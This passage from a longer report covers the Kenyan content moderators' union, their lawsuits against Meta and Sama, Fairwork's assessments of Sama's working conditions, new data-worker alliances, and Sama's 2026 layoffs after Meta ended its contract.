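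No known report says that the Registrar has since approved or refused the union. In June 2026, AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* still listed it among organizations that moderators were "beginning to establish". The last clear account of its status is Oyange's from spring 2024, when the union was unregistered and waiting for an answer.

### Why organizing was difficult

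Many workers were afraid to join openly. Mathenge told Context that some had joined in secret because they supported families and would struggle to find another job. Kenyan law forbids employers from dismissing or disadvantaging anyone for past, present or expected union membership. But a worker who loses a job has to get by without that income until a court enforces the right, and Motaung's case was still unresolved years after his dismissal.

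Moderators from abroad were hired for languages that made them hard to replace, but they risked losing their right to stay in Kenya as well as their wages. In the March lawsuit, the plaintiffs said that many of them were in Kenya on work permits and that some were refugees who could not safely go home. Kgomo told Hendrix in December 2023 that they had gone eight months without pay, that most of the foreign plaintiffs' permits had expired, and that many probably could not afford a flight home.

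Confidentiality agreements made it harder for workers to compare conditions or ask for outside help. Malgwi told Coda Story that she had signed an agreement warning of legal consequences if she told anyone that she reviewed content for Facebook. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reported that the Data Labelers Association, another Kenyan group, was still fighting such agreements after the 2023 campaign.

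The union's best-known organizers were often out of work. Oyange found another job a month after leaving Majorel but soon quit because of flashbacks and insomnia. Later a recruiter seemed impressed with him, but the company turned him down, and contacts there told him that his public advocacy would complicate things. People who used to work in a sector may hold office in its union, but only those who still work in it may be voting members. If employers refuse to hire activists, the union therefore loses their votes, though they can still serve as leaders.

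Kenyan law allows a union to have members at several employers, so Sama and Majorel workers could belong to the same one. It is harder to say whether moderation and labeling form one sector, and job titles such as Oyange's "customer service representative" could add to the confusion. If the Registrar decides that they are separate sectors, the union's constitution must protect the interests of each group. Bargaining would be even harder, because the union would need recognition from each outsourcing firm or from a group of them acting together. An agreement with Majorel alone would not cover the labelers at Sama, and it would bind Meta or TikTok only if they signed it.

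## What has changed for the workers since the vote

Since the vote, Kenyan courts have ruled that moderators can sue Meta, but they have not ruled that Meta owes them anything. Sama raised its lowest salaries slightly and rewrote many of its policies, then announced mass layoffs when it lost Meta's business.

### The courts: jurisdiction and liability

If a court holds a client company responsible for its contractor's employees, the client can no longer avoid the cost of bad conditions by outsourcing. To get that result, the moderators must win on both jurisdiction and liability. Jurisdiction is the court's power to hear a claim against Meta, which is not registered in Kenya. Liability means that Meta broke the law and owes the moderators a remedy. So far they have won only on jurisdiction.

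Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* traces the rulings. In February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from Motaung's case. Motaung's lawyers had argued that Meta does business in Kenya, whether or not it has registered there, because it offers Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp to people in the country and earns advertising revenue there. Meta challenged the ruling. Motaung did not get permission to serve court papers on Meta in the United States and Ireland until January 2024, and this step only notifies a defendant of the case.

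The larger group of moderators made more progress in court. A labor court judge called Meta their "true employer", partly because they reviewed posts in Facebook's own software. On 2 June 2023 Justice Byram Ongaya issued interim orders, which apply only until the court decides the case. They required Sama to halt the redundancies and keep paying the moderators, and Meta to provide medical, psychiatric and psychological care. The "true employer" finding contradicts Meta's main defense, but it came before any trial, and a judge who has heard all the evidence could disagree.

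The orders seem to have helped the moderators little, since Kgomo says they were still unpaid that December. The same month, Justice Mathews Nduma Nderi declined to hold Meta in contempt over the missing pay, finding no deliberate contempt, according to DW (2023).

In August 2023 the two sides also agreed to 21 days of mediation under Willy Mutunga, a former chief justice, but the talks collapsed in October. Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, said the companies kept asking for more time and then refused to take accountability. The companies' lawyers told the court they thought the mediation was making good progress, according to Africanews' *Kenyan Facebook moderators accuse Meta of not negotiating sincerely* (2023). DW reports that the moderators rejected an offer as too low, which is compatible with Mutemi's account, since a company can offer money without admitting fault.

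In September 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in both cases. The ruling was the moderators' biggest legal victory, but it established only that a Kenyan court could hear their claims. A trial would still have to decide whether Sama acted as Meta's agent, as Motaung's lawyers argue, and why Sama dismissed him. Sama says he bullied and coerced colleagues, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*.

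The amount of money at stake is unclear. Newsday reported that the larger group wanted $1.6 billion, or more than $8 million per person. Nothias gives the same figure for a restitution fund in a different lawsuit, over Facebook posts during the war in Ethiopia, so reporters may have confused the two cases.

Justice Nduma Nderi was due to rule in Motaung's case and the group's case on 12 February 2026, but the court postponed both rulings without setting a new date. The moderators considered asking the Chief Justice to intervene, according to Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026). No later ruling has come to light. Motaung sued in May 2022 and is still waiting for a trial.

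If the case goes to trial, the moderators will have strong evidence of harm. Dr. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Nairobi's Kenyatta National Hospital, diagnosed more than 140 of them with severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), generalized anxiety disorder and major depression. Odongo reports in *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (2026) that 81% of those evaluated had severe or extremely severe PTSD, with symptoms lasting at least a year after they left the job. At least 40 were misusing alcohol, drugs or medication. Four developed an aversion to patterns of small holes after seeing holes in decomposing bodies. Kanyanya concluded that their work as Facebook moderators was the main cause.

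The diagnoses don't show how common PTSD is among moderators, because the people most badly affected may have been the most likely to sue. Many of the plaintiffs had also lost their income and their right to stay in Kenya, which could have made their symptoms worse but would not explain a fear of holes that began with pictures of corpses. Meta, Sama and Majorel deny the moderators' claims and say that professionals looked after the moderators' mental health (Muthoni, 2026, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). Even if Meta accepted every diagnosis, it could argue that Sama alone was responsible.

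The location of the work has mattered in court. Gathimba (2026) reports in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that, in the Ethiopian case, the High Court held that Kenyan courts had jurisdiction because Facebook had a content review center in Nairobi when the petitioners sued. Closing such a center might not make a client company safer, because Motaung's lawyers relied on Meta's users and advertising in Kenya, which Meta keeps even when a contractor leaves.

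Parliament could also change who is liable. HapaKenya's *The Oversight Lab blasts Meta, Sama following 1,108 layoffs in Kenya* (2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, which campaigns for accountability in Africa's technology sector, said in April 2026 that the Senate had passed a bill granting technology companies immunity from claims over rights violations. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* describes what appears to be the same bill as stopping outsourcing firms from evading responsibility. Both descriptions could be accurate if the bill makes outsourcing firms liable instead of their clients. That would hurt the moderators, whose lawsuits depend on holding Meta liable. Thirty-five workers have challenged the bill in court.

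### What Sama changed, and why

An outsourcing firm can improve its pay and management without waiting for a court ruling. The best record of what Sama changed is Fairwork (2025), published by a University of Oxford research project that assesses working conditions.

Fairwork scores companies out of ten, with two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. A company must earn the first point in a category before it can earn the second. Researchers study public documents, question managers and interview workers. Outside reviewers then score the evidence independently. They award a point only if the evidence is sufficient, so a company that treats workers well can still miss a point if it can't prove it.

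Sama invited Fairwork to assess it in 2023 and initially scored zero. It then supplied more evidence and introduced 24 changes, which raised its score to five. For a follow-up completed in October 2025, Sama cooperated but did not let the researchers visit its sites in Kenya and Uganda or survey its whole workforce. Fairwork instead interviewed 32 workers, most of whom it reached through unions, worker groups, other contacts and social media. Fairwork doesn't present the sample as representative. Recruiting this way may attract people with complaints, an objection Sama could have answered by allowing the survey.

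Fairwork's new score for Sama was three. Fairwork found that some conditions had improved, and the drop in the score doesn't mean that conditions got worse. In 2023 it had given Sama credit for commitments, but two years later it could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the 24. Sama lost its point for a living wage because its calculation left out the cost of feeding a worker's dependents. It also lost the point for paid leave and a safety net because workers on casual contracts did not get them.

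During the follow-up, Sama made or promised another 22 changes. It raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya from 30,120 to 30,805 shillings (about $238), a 2.3% increase. The new salary is almost 50% more than the basic salary of the labelers who worked for OpenAI in 2021 and 2022, without adjusting for inflation. But workers told Fairwork that they lived "hand to mouth" and sometimes had to borrow.

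A change to the overtime policy may be worth more than the raise. Workers had said that time spent correcting tasks and attending meetings and wellness sessions could go unpaid, and Sama agreed to count it as working time. In a 45-hour week, a 2.3% raise is worth about one hour's pay. Anyone who had been working unpaid for more than that each week would gain more from the new policy, if managers followed it.

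Fairwork gave Sama no points for representation. Sama had promised in a policy not to interfere with unions or collective bargaining, but it had not recognized any independent workers' body or taken steps toward a collective agreement. One worker said, "Freedom of speech is there on paper but not in practice." Workers were especially afraid of the "bench", the unpaid wait between fixed-term contracts. According to AlgorithmWatch, benched workers remain on call, which in effect prevents them from taking another job. An employer that uses such contracts can wait for an organizer's contract to expire instead of dismissing them. Sama promised to keep workers' complaints out of decisions about renewal, but Fairwork could not yet tell whether this worked.

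Fairwork's researchers prompted most of these changes directly. They showed Sama its provisional scores and a list of suggested improvements, and Sama could then submit more evidence before the scores became final. Unions helped find workers to interview, but Fairwork does not describe any negotiation between Sama and a union, or report that a client asked for any of the changes.

The moderators' lawsuits and bad press may explain why Sama wanted an outside assessment in 2023. Sama also advertises itself as an ethical company, so it had a commercial reason to seek a good score. Neither motive obliged it to keep its promises. Fairwork can lower a company's score for breaking promises, whereas a union with a signed agreement could take the company to court.

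Fairwork has since started a certification scheme that encourages client companies to write its standards into their contracts with suppliers. Suppliers would then have more to lose by breaking a promise, because they would also be breaching a contract with a customer.

### New organizations and what they have won

*How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites figures from SOMO, a Dutch research center, showing that almost 500 companies collect or label data for AI and that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries. With so many firms for clients to choose from, some workers are organizing across employers and borders.

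In Kenya, the Data Labelers Association is organizing people who work for different companies, including online platforms. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to spend eight hours a day labeling pornography frame by frame for an AI data company, then work a second job impersonating AI companions in sexual chats. The association wants better pay, benefits and mental health care, and an end to restrictive nondisclosure agreements, but it has no known agreement with an employer. Koebler reports that in February 2026 it held one of its largest events, at the Nairobi Arboretum, to sign up members.

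The Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators, launched in Nairobi in April 2025, brought together workers from nine countries. Kenya's Communication Workers Union took part and was already helping technology workers organize, according to UNI Global Union's *Content moderators launch first-ever global alliance, demand safe working conditions* (2025). Its involvement could help moderators in Nairobi because, unlike their own union, it is already registered, though it would still need recognition from employers.

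In June 2025 the alliance published eight protocols, which UNI Global Union's *Global content moderators alliance demands Mental Health Protocols in Tech supply chain* (2025) sets out. They call for:

- limits on exposure to disturbing material
- no quotas for the worst content and reasonable ones for the rest
- regular trauma training for moderators and supervisors
- counseling at any hour, continuing after the contract ends
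- permanent contracts and living wages
- elected health and safety committees
- protection for migrant workers
- the right to organize and bargain collectively

The alliance addressed these demands to technology companies such as Meta, TikTok, Alphabet and OpenAI, arguing that these companies control the rules, tools and performance measures. Unions from the nine countries ratified the protocols, but the companies did not sign them.

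The research behind the protocols, a survey of 206 moderators and interviews with more than 40, also shows why protective tools alone may not be enough. Some platforms now blur gore, as Roberts had suggested, but moderators told UNI Global Union that they had to remove the blur to label images precisely, which slowed them down. Many therefore left the tool off to meet their targets. Two moderators could switch off disturbing content, but then they often received few or no tasks and no pay for that time. Both tools would be more useful if the employer also changed its targets and pay.

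UNI has one agreement that covers Kenya. At the end of 2022, before the Nairobi vote, it signed a global agreement with Teleperformance, an outsourcing firm with 490,000 employees. The company agreed to respect collective bargaining and not to oppose workers who organize. Moderators at Teleperformance in Colombia have since won a collective agreement. In Kenya and Portugal, as of June 2025, moderators were still organizing with national unions and putting the global agreement into practice. The global agreement gives Kenyan moderators a better chance to bargain but does not set their wages.

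The newest organization is Data Workers United, which held its first event online in late November 2026 with more than 100 people. Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, reports that data workers from countries including Kenya, Argentina and Germany founded it with the Distributed AI Research Institute and Superrr. Miceli, who co-wrote the Noema essay, leads research at the institute. Superrr helped pay for the 2023 meeting in Nairobi.

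Over the next two years the new group plans to offer training, connect workers with one another and support them in labor disputes. It is considering a global congress in fall 2027. It is too new to have won anything. Its money comes from a philanthropic organization in the network of Pam Omidyar and eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Members' dues would be a more secure source of funding for a long dispute, but people who earn a few dollars a day can't contribute much.

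### Meta's exit from Sama

Margarida Silva, who wrote SOMO's report, told Arends that large technology companies could use their power over contractors to ensure good working conditions. Roberts similarly argued that the companies could have chosen a different model. Bad publicity may push a client to use that power, but it may also push the client to drop the contractor, and then the workers lose their jobs.

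Some of the labeling Sama still did for Meta involved Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, which can record what the wearer sees and hears. In February 2026 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an investigation into the intimate recordings the glasses captured and what Meta did with them. A Sama worker whom Arends calls Grace said Meta cleared the workers' task queues around midnight on the day the investigation appeared. Grace also said managers began looking for the source of the leak and threatened whoever was responsible. According to Muthoni, Sama told employees on 5 March not to comment to journalists and to report any inquiry to their managers.

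On 16 April Sama announced that it would cut 1,108 jobs, about a third of its Kenyan workforce by Fairwork's 2025 count. Sama said the cuts were because Meta had ended the contract. Grace said workers heard that Meta ended it because of the Swedish investigation. Neither Meta nor Sama answered Arends's questions.

Thirty former workers have since sued, and some give a different account of the cuts. One, whom Muthoni calls MAE, alleges that Sama declared the jobs redundant to frustrate complaints about the work, some of which had become public. MAE labeled images and audio and says the material included sexual and violent content involving children. Another says that Sama announced the cuts at a meeting after workers protested its handling of their concerns. The workers want the court to void their nondisclosure agreements and award them 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million.

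The workers' accounts fit the timing, and Grace's detail about the queues suggests that Meta reacted to the investigation immediately. But that detail comes from one anonymous worker, and Meta may also have had commercial reasons. In 2025 it made a major deal with Scale AI, another data-labeling company, which could have reduced its need for Sama. There is no direct evidence that Meta left because of the union or the Data Labelers Association. Even if the leak to a journalist caused the exit, that would not show that Meta was reacting to union organizing.

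How Sama carried out the cuts is also disputed. Sama said it was complying with Kenya's Employment Act and supporting its employees "with care and respect". The Oversight Lab called the process unlawful because workers reportedly had to leave the premises by 22 April, six days after the announcement. MAE gives 30 April as the date of dismissal, so workers may have had to leave the office before their jobs ended. Grace, who had worked at Sama for more than a decade and earned about 30,000 shillings a month before tax, said the firm offered only counseling.

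Kenya's government has an interest in keeping such companies in the country. Around the time of the layoffs, it was celebrating a $10 million pledge, expected to bring 2,000 jobs, from ADEC Innovations, an outsourcing company based in the Philippines. Kings Korodi, co-founder of the advocacy group Techworker Community Africa, told Arends that the government is slow to protect workers because it wants to attract this investment.

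In November 2026 the Oversight Lab called for compensation for data workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing, according to Ngugi. By then Sama was liquidating, so the improvements Fairwork had recorded there were of little use to its workers. A firm in liquidation may also be unable to pay court awards, which makes it more important for the moderators to establish that Meta is liable.
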